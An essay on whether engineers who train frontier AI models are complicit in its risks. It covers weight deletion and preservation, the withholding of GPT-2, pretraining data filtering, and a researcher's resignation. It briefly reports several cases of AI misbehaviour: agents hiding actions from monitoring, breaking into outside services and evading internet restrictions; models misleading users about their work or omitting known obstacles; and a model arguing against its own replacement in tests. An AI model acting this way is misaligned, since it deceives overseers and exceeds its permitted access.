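The weights file is the easiest to get rid of. A company that owns the disks can erase the weights and the checkpoints from which somebody could finish the run again. An engineer may have the access to do this but not the authority, and one who erased a model without permission could expect to lose her job and perhaps face prosecution.

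Copies are much harder to get rid of. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once the public can download it. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

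Executives decide whether to publish weights, but some training engineers help prevent theft. If a network engineer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Her work to keep the model reversible may then outweigh what she contributed to its permanence by replacing a switch.

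An AI agent could also steal trained weights. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

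A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without getting the file, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card (the company's safety report on the model), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An ability copied this way would survive even if OpenAI erased the original model.

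Of the four, training engineers influence know-how the most. They write the software and the records of failed experiments, teach new colleagues, and take what they know to other companies. By Denain and Wu's figures, if OpenAI had erased every model its final training runs produced in 2024, it would have destroyed the results of about $480 million of compute and kept whatever it had learned from the other $4.5 billion of research compute. Repeating a run also takes far fewer people than doing it the first time.

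Most of the dependence on a model is created by people other than the engineers who trained it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 it retired GPT-4o, and so many users complained that the company quickly brought the older model back. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces the new models for users of ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex and for outside developers, all of whom may build their routines around them. But a business that writes its letters with one company's model can usually switch to another's. It comes to depend on having some good model, which is a reason to worry about gradual disempowerment but makes any single training run less important.

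Training engineers create one kind of dependence when they build new models from an old one. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built three generations of products on GPT-4o's pretraining, withdrawing that base model after the first generation would have meant rebuilding all the later work. A run lead can reduce this risk by planning a replacement early, but a network engineer has almost no say in it.

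### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI's first serious attempt to withhold a language model failed because others had the know-how to reproduce it. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. It released only a small version at first and planned to release larger ones in stages, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news or abuse it in other ways. Shevlane interviewed many of the people involved for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation at Oxford.

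Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, with no previous experience of that kind of model or the main software. Google had given him free use of about $43,000 worth of computing. A call with OpenAI's policy team didn't fully persuade him to hold back. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that the field needed a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once and didn't publish his weights. His model later turned out to be much worse than GPT-2.

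In August two graduate students at Brown University published a model roughly as good as the original. They used $500,000 of free computing from Google, mostly on variations that didn't help, and the first of their ten models was the best. One of the students thought a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. Salesforce, a business software company, published a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI released its own in November. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the other models had contributed to that decision.

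Shevlane estimates that withholding GPT-2 delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months. He calls it a partial success, partly because several companies followed OpenAI's example. Nvidia published the code for an even larger model but kept the weights, and Hugging Face said it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. The delay may not have prevented much harm, since OpenAI reported in November that the flood of machine-written disinformation it had worried about had not appeared.

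The students depended on Google, which helped because it wanted researchers to use its chips. Nobody will lend a student enough computing power to reproduce a frontier model in 2026. But other labs can afford it, and their engineers already know most of what they need.

### What deletion would achieve

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates of six to twelve months. Both are gaps in general ability, while Shevlane's four to seven months refers to the copying of one model, so the comparison is inexact. Still, Epoch AI's gap is no longer than Shevlane's, which dates from a time when copying a model cost less than a car.

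Suppose Lab X finishes a model that gives criminals a new ability, and an open model with the same ability appears four months later. Each month, the open model has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a successful attack. Lab X could keep its own model in use or erase it on the first day. The figures below assume that attackers use Lab X's model for four months and then switch to the open one.

| Monthly risk from Lab X's model | Chance of an attack in the first year if Lab X keeps it | If Lab X erases it |
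|---|---|---|
| 1%, the same as the open model | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.2%, because its safeguards work | 8.5% | 7.7% |

Erasing the model removes about a third of the year's risk in the first case and less than a tenth in the second. Lab X can monitor its customers and refuse dangerous requests. If it does this well, the months that deletion makes safer would already have been the safest of the year. Similarly, if a medical model would save lives, patients would lose about four months of its help if it were deleted, not all of it.

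This probably understates the value of deletion in some cases. Four months is long enough for hospitals to repair much of their vulnerable software if somebody warns them. Open developers also learn from closed models, through distillation and by seeing what is possible, so the open model might have arrived later if Lab X had never released its own. If all the leading labs erased their newest models together, the gap might be far longer than four months, because open developers would lose most of the models they learn from.

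However, other closed labs may reach the same ability within weeks, in which case erasing Lab X's model would achieve even less than the table shows. A training engineer who thinks frontier development is wrong can therefore take little comfort in the fact that the model can be deleted. She also can't say that her work made the danger permanent if the danger would have existed by the summer without her. Her work adds to the lasting danger mostly through the know-how she contributed.

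### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

The most deliberate step towards making weights permanent came from Anthropic's leaders. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Engineers do not trigger this promise by finishing a training run, because it doesn't cover models that never get beyond experiments.

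Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models but usually stops running them, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, this was the first retirement to follow the full process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement. The weights still exist, but public access to the model is no longer guaranteed.

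Anthropic gave several reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. More speculatively, the models might have interests that deserve some consideration. The policy is also meant to improve safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no acceptable way to prevent the replacement. Anthropic hopes that a model will find retirement less threatening if its weights are preserved.

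Anthropic treats deleting a model as irreversible and says that preserving it avoids "irreversibly closing any doors". A lab that deletes a model can train another with much the same abilities, but chance affects each training run, so the new model would not have quite the same character. Deletion is therefore irreversible for anyone who cares about that particular model, though a lab can fairly easily replace its abilities.

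In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says he thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. He accepts that the reasons for the promise are considerable, except the one about frightened models. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy because the opposite would provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should not have built that AI. His main objection is that a model might turn out, months after release, to be able to help build biological weapons. The company would need to shut it down immediately, and if it kept the weights, somebody could steal them or an AI could copy them out.

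The seriousness of this risk depends heavily on how long the ability stays rare. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent a year, it is almost 10 per cent over ten years of storage. But if open models reach the same ability after four months, only a theft in those four months gives the thief anything new, and the chance of that is about a third of 1 per cent. Haggstrom's argument against preservation is therefore weak for Claude Opus 3 and much stronger for a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody else has matched. As a sensible compromise, one of his readers suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure building for researchers to study, with a fixed date for deleting it.

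The engineers who trained the model don't decide what happens to it in either case. But they may know better than anyone what it can do, so they would be at fault if they kept quiet about a dangerous ability while their managers decided what to preserve.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

If finishing a run locked in its use, a company could not stop between training and release. OpenAI did so several times in 2026.

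OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into four other services, which the company didn't name. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the models' training environments. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

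OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

Stopping a training run is technically easy because engineers save checkpoints in case of crashes. The run can resume from a checkpoint after the chief executive halts it, just as it can after a network switch fails. The engineers who made training robust have thus made it easier both to stop and to continue, so it is hard to say that they locked anyone into continuing.

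The pressure to resume comes largely from money. If OpenAI spends a fifth of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on training, a two-week halt in training would leave about $380 million of computing idle. The real figure must be lower, because some work continued and the company could use the chips for other things. Still, OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Executives took on most of that pressure when they signed the contracts for the chips. Neither pause lasted long enough to show whether executives could resist it for a year.

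OpenAI's decision to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against lock-in, because the company already had a product to sell. The model wrote better than its predecessor and worked more independently on long tasks, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without permission, or used outside tools when that was risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted a model that stays within its limits but doesn't give up when a task becomes difficult.

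Some of the work behind a cancelled model can still reach the public. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reported that OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, the product of pretraining, for later GPT-6 models. Suppose OpenAI builds three more models on that base, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of release. The chance that the public gets at least one of them is then 99.2 per cent, while an RL engineer who worked on only one has an 80 per cent chance of seeing her work released. The 99.2 per cent figure is too high, because a fault in the base could spoil all three models. Even so, a cancelled release undoes much more of the RL staff's work than of the pretraining staff's.

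OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not indicate whether the two share a base model. According to the system card, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That seems a little like the fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The habit could have come from a shared base, but similar RL methods could also produce it in two unrelated models.

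The timing is also a reminder of where the commercial pressure comes from. Bloomberg pointed out that the launch came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares on the stock market.

### Knowledge that pretraining leaves out

The best argument that training engineers do something irreversible is based on what they put into the weights. Later training changes a model's behavior more easily than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath. RL staff can teach a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, but if the weights get out, someone else can train the refusals away, generally within a few hundred steps.

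Someone who doesn't want the model to help with biological weapons might therefore do better to keep the subject out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several models of identical design from scratch, some of them on a filtered version of the data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

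To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to draw up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. They flagged any document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents. In the simplest version, they discarded every flagged document. In another, they used a small classifier during the last part of training to identify harmless documents among those flagged and put them back, so that the model lost less knowledge of ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

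They then tested the models with questions from a public benchmark on the science behind biological threats. The benchmark needed some fixing, because a model could get 46 per cent on the four-way multiple-choice version just by picking the longest answer. On a harder version that didn't let the model compare answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their performance in other subjects did not noticeably decline.

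The most important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in up to 10,000 steps, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it. The best existing safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much training. Training on harmless encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

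These results concern small models and facts that are only related to dangerous ones. Nobody asked the models to plan an attack, and a frontier model might be able to work out some of the filtered material from the chemistry and biology that remained. The retraining attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a government or a rich criminal group could go much further. Filtering also did not help when the researchers gave the model the relevant passage, because it could read the answer there. A different technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, did help in that case, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the text.

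Filtering may work less well for some subjects. The attack on the hospital would require skill in programming and finding software faults, which customers pay for. A filter that removed these skills would ruin the product, and RL could restore many of them. Specialised virology is a better target because most users will never need it.

Where filtering works, pretraining staff can keep material out of the model, which nobody after them can do. The executive who releases the model can add monitoring and refusals, but she cannot easily remove what it learned from millions of documents. Filtering also takes little computing. The amount depends on how much text the filter has to read, while the computing needed for training also rises with the size of the model, so a frontier lab would probably use a much smaller share of its computing on filtering than the researchers did.

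A pretraining researcher who could have filtered the data and didn't may be to blame for the omission, even if her lab's project is justified. Society has an interest in safer models whether frontier development is good or bad, so the usual defence that the benefits outweigh the risks does not excuse leaving out an easy precaution. She would have an excuse if the filter would have removed knowledge that vaccine researchers needed, or if her manager had refused to allow it. In the second case, the blame falls mainly on the run lead, who decides on the data, and not on the network engineer, who has no part in that decision.

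Outsiders can rarely tell who deserves this criticism. By 2025, several frontier developers had said that they filter dangerous material out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the results. The evidence for filtering was much thinner before 2025, so it would be unfair to judge an engineer who trained a model in 2022 by what engineers learned later.

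A lab that fails to filter its pretraining data can at first correct the omission by replacing the model with one trained on better data, and it can monitor customers' requests in the meantime. It loses that chance if it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. A pretraining researcher whose company plans an open release therefore has a particularly strong duty to filter, because her choice of data may be impossible to correct after the first download. Researchers at closed labs have a similar duty because their weights could be stolen, but it is weaker.

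## What training engineers know, intend and can justify

A pretraining researcher who leaves dangerous material in a model doesn't deserve blame just because nobody can remove it later. She may never have heard of the filter that could have kept it out, or a colleague may have switched the filter off without telling her. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity: the person's contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, she must know that she is contributing, and she must know that the act she contributes to is wrong. She also meets either of the last two conditions if she is at fault for not knowing.

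A network engineer can hardly claim not to know that she contributes to frontier training, since the job advertisement probably mentioned it. She may know much less about any particular model, because labs keep many details from their own staff to prevent leaks. If the run lead hides from her that the next run will teach the model to break into software, she isn't to blame for that part of the training. Otherwise, she can only defend herself by arguing that she had no real choice or no good reason to think the work was wrong.

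### Pay, visas and unvested shares

An engineer who takes a job for its high salary still accepts it freely, even if the money makes the offer hard to refuse. If she turned down a lab's offer of $1.5 million a year, she would be no worse off than before, and somebody with her skills usually has a good job elsewhere. She would be coerced if a gang threatened to hurt her family unless she repaired a switch, because refusing would then leave her much worse off than before.

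Engineers also change employers easily, as the hiring of Pang, Karpathy and Nordeen shows. But moving between labs doesn't take them out of frontier training. The network engineer can probably leave the field more easily than the pretraining researcher, because hardly anyone outside the labs needs someone who can design a very large training run. But the researcher is more likely to have savings.

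Foreign engineers have a better excuse for staying. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after she stops working to find another sponsor. A rival lab could sponsor her in that time, but a small charity might not be able to.

Unvested shares put a subtler pressure on an engineer, because if she leaves she loses something she already half thinks of as hers. Suppose a lab grants her $4 million of shares, vesting in equal quarterly parts over four years. She is never more than three months away from the next $250,000. She can sincerely plan to leave after the next payment, make the same plan again the following quarter, and still be there at the end of the fourth year. This is a good explanation of why people stay, but an engineer who would lose money by leaving is still free to leave.

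Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The threat of losing shares gave engineers some excuse for keeping quiet about the company, but it didn't excuse continuing to work there.

Staff who object also have options short of resigning. The AI ethicist Tricia Griffin mentions one, "malicious compliance", in *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University interview about her doctoral research. It means doing a bad job on purpose or claiming that an unethical request is technically impossible. The team that gave low priority to spying on garment workers did something similar. Malicious compliance is a poor option on a training cluster, because an engineer who pretended that she couldn't find a fault would be deceiving her colleagues,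 including any who were waiting to run safety experiments on the same machines.

### What Jacob Coxon knew, and when

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best public record of what a training researcher knew about the danger of his work, and for how long. As a schoolboy he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that an AI much cleverer than people could escape their control and destroy them. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and then traded commodities. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, and went into pretraining. His former colleague Will DePue says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that "Jacob is building the brain" and someone else then trains it to behave.

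A friend tried to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. Coxon says he was worried about superintelligence at the time but assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if they ever needed to. DePue remembers him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned.

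He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that both his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were racing towards AI that improves itself. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports him as saying that staff at OpenAI had not really grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

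Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might make him seem biased towards it, but he criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, and the slowdown he wanted would probably lower the value of those shares.

In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This is consistent with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly if his complaint is about the race itself, since a company can take more precautions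 than its competitor and still be moving much too fast.

Two colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, although he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

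Critics mostly complained that Coxon had been vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents and examples that regulators could act on, and thought he had not told people what to do. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the fear to produce bad policy, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that he had revealed no specific wrongdoing by either company. Gizmodo doubted his claim that the AI race was the most dangerous thing people were doing, because a war involving the world's largest nuclear arsenal was still going on. Others saw the resignation as part of a plot by AI safety groups to win regulation. Coxon says he made the decision alone and only then asked those groups for advice.

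Forlini is right that Coxon's post contained no evidence a regulator could use. She is less fair about his proposals, since he did suggest agreements between the labs to slow down, a temporary ban on some kinds of progress, and limits on AI that improves itself. Coxon says he only repeated in public what researchers tell each other in private, and he does not call himself a whistleblower. His claim about those private conversations is useful for judging what engineers know, but it is one man's report of what his colleagues say. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that this was true of them, but both work on safety and may well worry more than the people who run the clusters.

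If frontier development is wrong, Coxon probably met all three of Lepora and Goodin's conditions long before he resigned. He had known the argument since school, and a friend had applied it directly to his job. His best defence for those years is that he believed governments would step in, which was not foolish in 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and the heads of the labs were asking for regulation. By 2026 he no longer believed it, and he left. His resignation does not make his earlier work any worse, and keeping quiet does not lessen the blame on a colleague who knew as much and stayed.

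### Staff who expect no catastrophe

Many people in the field don't share Hubinger's estimate. Marks says senior staff are more concerned than junior staff, and most of the people who repair switches are not senior. Nolan mentions a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey is old, and few of the researchers it covered worked at frontier labs. Some people expect far less danger. Griffin, who takes the ethics of AI very seriously, says that the robot apocalypse "is not nigh" and that chief executives have a financial reason to make their technology sound more powerful than it is.

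There is little reason to doubt these people's sincerity, but sincerity alone doesn't excuse them. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs. He reminds himself how many voyages it has survived, talks himself out of his doubts, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

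An engineer with unvested shares has the same motive as the shipowner to believe what suits her. That motive doesn't make her belief false or show that she ignored the evidence. If she has read the arguments that her work is dangerous and can say where she thinks they go wrong, she has examined the evidence, which the shipowner failed to do. Her ignorance is culpable in Lepora and Goodin's sense if she has avoided the subject for years because she finds it unpleasant.

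She also has to consider that better-informed colleagues disagree with her. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but accepts a one-in-five chance that Hubinger is right and the true figure is 10 per cent. Her estimate should then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 2.1 per cent, over 20 times her original figure. She should give weight only to people who are well placed to know, since otherwise anyone could block any project by announcing a frightening number. Hubinger is better placed than most, because his job is to find out whether his company can control its models.

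An engineer can also know all the facts and still think the gamble is acceptable. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral mistake of this kind is an excuse. Gideon Rosen argues that it can be, and gives the example of an ancient slaveholder who had never come across the idea that slavery was wrong. Elizabeth Harman replies that people are to blame for acting on false moral beliefs even if they came by them innocently. This dispute may not matter in the engineer's case, because Rosen's excuse is for people who have had no good opportunity to learn better, and an engineer at a frontier lab in late 2026 could hear objections to the gamble from her own colleagues.

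How much danger an engineer could reasonably have expected also depends on the date and on the harm in question. Before July 2026, she could reasonably think it unlikely that a model in testing would break into another company. That was much harder to believe after the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer who thinks human extinction is science fiction may still know that criminals use AI to attack hospitals, so her doubts about superintelligence excuse her only from the charge of risking extinction.

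### Makers and takers of the plan

Two engineers may know equally well what they are contributing to but have very different roles in deciding on it. Lepora and Goodin distinguish plan-makers, who help form the plan behind a wrong, from plan-takers, who carry out a plan formed by others. In their example, one scientist helps draw up the plan for a nuclear bomb, while a colleague does a technical job on the bomb to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Lepora and Goodin regard both as complicit in producing weapons of mass destruction. The colleague's work may even be essential, but she did not help decide that there should be a bomb.

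The run lead is the training engineer most like the scientist who drew up the plan, because she makes the main decisions about a run. But someone else may have set the larger plan. If the chief executive has already promised investors a bigger model by the spring, the run lead can choose how to build it but perhaps not whether to build it. The network engineer is more like the scientist who works to a specification, except when the company asks her to help design the next cluster.

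Lepora and Goodin also distinguish plan-takers who adopt a plan from those who merely accept it. Someone who has adopted the plan wants it to work, so she watches what her colleagues do and adjusts her own work to fit. Someone who merely accepts it does only what it requires, even when she can see that this will defeat the plan's purpose. A training cluster would soon stop running if everyone worked this way. On the run that restarted more than forty times from the same checkpoint, an engineer who merely accepted the plan could have let it keep restarting because that was the procedure.

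The labs therefore need engineers who adopt the plan. If an engineer comes in at night to find a faulty switch, that is fairly weak evidence that she has adopted it, since people also work hard because they enjoy solving problems or don't want to let the team down.

Sharing a wrongdoer's purpose is a further step. No training engineer shares the purpose of a gang that attacks a hospital, and hardly anybody at a lab wants a catastrophe. But if the wrong is reckless racing, the purpose is to get ahead of the other labs, and many engineers share it. Lepora and Goodin treat sharing a purpose as a matter of degree, partly because people have several purposes at once. An engineer may hope her lab wins because her shares will rise, yet do the job mostly because she finds networks interesting. One way to judge how much she shares the purpose of winning is to ask whether she would do the same work,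 for the same pay, at a lab that wasn't trying to get ahead.

Some philosophers think purpose should count for much more. Christopher Kutz holds that a person is complicit only if she intends to play her part in what the group does. Lepora and Goodin reply that people often contribute to a project without joining it, for example by giving money to a Boy Scout at the door, or as the United States did when it lent ships to Britain before entering the war. A lab's employees have joined the project, so if it is wrong they are likely to be complicit on either account. The disagreement matters more for companies that supply chips or electricity, because they contribute from outside.

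American criminal law usually sets a more lenient standard than Lepora and Goodin do. When the American Law Institute drafted its Model Penal Code, it considered whether knowingly helping with a crime was enough to make someone an accomplice, but decided to require purpose, meaning that the person must want the crime to succeed. By that standard, an engineer who knew about the risk and regretted it would be unlikely to be prosecuted. But there are good reasons not to prosecute many people who deserve some blame, since a prison sentence is a much heavier penalty than a bad conscience.

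### Whether the job is an excuse

Plan-takers often say that they were only doing their job. Griffin, Green and colleagues (2025) reject this defence for AI developers in *Excuses, excuses*. They say that developers are central to the business and science of AI, but that the industry hardly treats them as moral agents. They draw on two philosophers who have studied what a professional role can justify, and on earlier writing about the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone to hold responsible when many people have each done a little.

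The philosopher Arthur Applbaum's best-known example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for the king and then for each of the revolutionary governments that followed. Sanson could say that he was practising a profession, not killing people. Applbaum thinks that renaming the act changes nothing for the person on the scaffold, and any justification for an execution has to come from the legal system behind it. Similarly, if the engineer's work is justified, it is justified by what the lab is doing, not by her job title.

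The other is Alasdair MacIntyre, who describes a German railway official called J. Early in his career J learned to think about timetables and to take no interest in what the trains carried. He went on scheduling them when they carried people to extermination camps, and said afterwards that it had not been his business to know. MacIntyre holds him responsible for his ignorance, because he had helped to keep his work separate from his conscience. J's case is far worse than anything a network engineer has done, but she too could spend a career making traffic move faster without asking what it was.

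Griffin and her colleagues argue from interview studies that most developers do not really think like J. They see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but they have nobody to discuss their choices with, and their workplaces discourage them from trying. Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. One had to balance fairness against safety in a system and chose a compromise without understanding what it would do. Such a developer has a partial excuse if her employer gave her no help, though she could still have asked for some.

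Frontier labs may be better places than most for engineers to discuss the dangers of their work. A developer who works alone on a hospital's scheduling system is unlikely to have colleagues who sign open letters about it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic argued about the dangers of their work for much of 2026, so a training engineer at either lab had many colleagues to consult.

Griffin thinks legal responsibility should usually lie with the company that deploys a system, or with its chief executive. She thinks developers should have to explain their choices, but not in court. A network engineer might have a good explanation for her work, but saying she was told to do it would not be enough.

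### The case for working at a careful lab

The best justification an engineer can give is probably the one Coxon heard at Anthropic, that others will build powerful AI anyway and a careful lab does more good at the frontier than outside the field. Such a lab can also show its rivals that precautions are practical. It has this influence only while its models are among the best, which requires excellent training engineers. By this reasoning, the engineers are making the world safer and are not accomplices.

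The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he mostly studied the risks of AI. He explained his reasons, speaking only for himself, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thought AI posed a substantial risk to humanity's survival, and he supported restraint in developing more capable AI. But he also thought, with a good deal of uncertainty, that working inside a frontier lab might be the most useful thing he could do about the risk.

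He helps write the document that sets out Claude's character. His decision is easier to defend than a training engineer's, because a better-behaved Claude would still be worth having if the careful-lab argument turned out to be wrong. A pretraining researcher makes the model more capable, and her work helps safety almost entirely through her company's position, so if the argument is wrong, she has mostly helped speed up the race.

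Nick Joseph, who has run training at Anthropic, gave part of the training engineer's case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that if a safety policy blocks a release until the safeguards are ready, the company has a commercial reason to finish them sooner. This works only if people are waiting for the product and the company is willing to hold it back. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, which makes that willingness look less certain than it did in 2024.

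Joseph's enthusiasm in 2026 for Karpathy's project to speed up pretraining research fits the same argument, since a careful lab that has to stay in front needs to do its research quickly. A critic would say that such a lab is racing, and that people in a race see their own speed as necessary.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent if the careful lab drops out. If it competes, the other labs hurry to keep up, which raises the risk by *a* percentage points. But if it takes the lead, which happens with probability *s*, its precautions reduce the risk by 4 points. Competing lowers the overall risk only if 4*s* is greater than *a*. The lab therefore needs more than a 25 per cent chance of leading if competition adds one point, and more than 75 per cent if it adds three. Excellent engineers increase *s*, but they probably increase *a* as well, because the other labs will work faster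 in response.

### How the argument feeds the race

Nobody knows the value of *a*, but the industry's history suggests that it isn't zero, because people who worried about a race have twice added a competitor to it. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop powerful AI on its own. Some of OpenAI's staff later thought that it was not careful enough. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021.

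Anyone who believes their own lab is the most careful can also make this argument. If the staff of three labs all believe this of their own lab, at least two groups are mistaken, and all three will work equally hard. An engineer therefore needs evidence from outside her own company. Coxon, who worked at two of the labs, clearly preferred Anthropic. Gonzales also reports the Future of Life Institute's grades for summer 2026, which gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C. Both got a D+ for preparing against existential risk. The grades cover evidence only up to early June, before the attack on Hugging Face. They support the claim that Anthropic is the more careful lab much better than the claim that it is careful enough.

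Hubinger's admission is awkward for the careful lab for the same reason. If it has no plan for controlling superintelligence, it is not obvious what the lab would do differently after reaching it first. Executives at both companies hope more capable models will help work out how to make their successors safe. They may be right, but the lab would then have to build the technology it was worried about and rely on it to solve the problem.

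Defenders reply that the race would go on without them, which is a good answer to the claim that they cause it. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody thinks they can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon accepts that the pressure exists, but he noticed what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. People who work at a lab have an interest in believing that its rivals are dangerous, because that belief makes their own jobs look necessary.

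Defenders can also point to September 2026, when Amodei and other leaders agreed within days of Coxon's resignation that the industry should slow down. A company that had dropped out years earlier could not have offered to slow down with the others. But Coxon, a researcher, set off that public debate by resigning. His case suggests that a training engineer can sometimes do more for safety by leaving than by staying, although a second or third resignation would probably attract much less attention.

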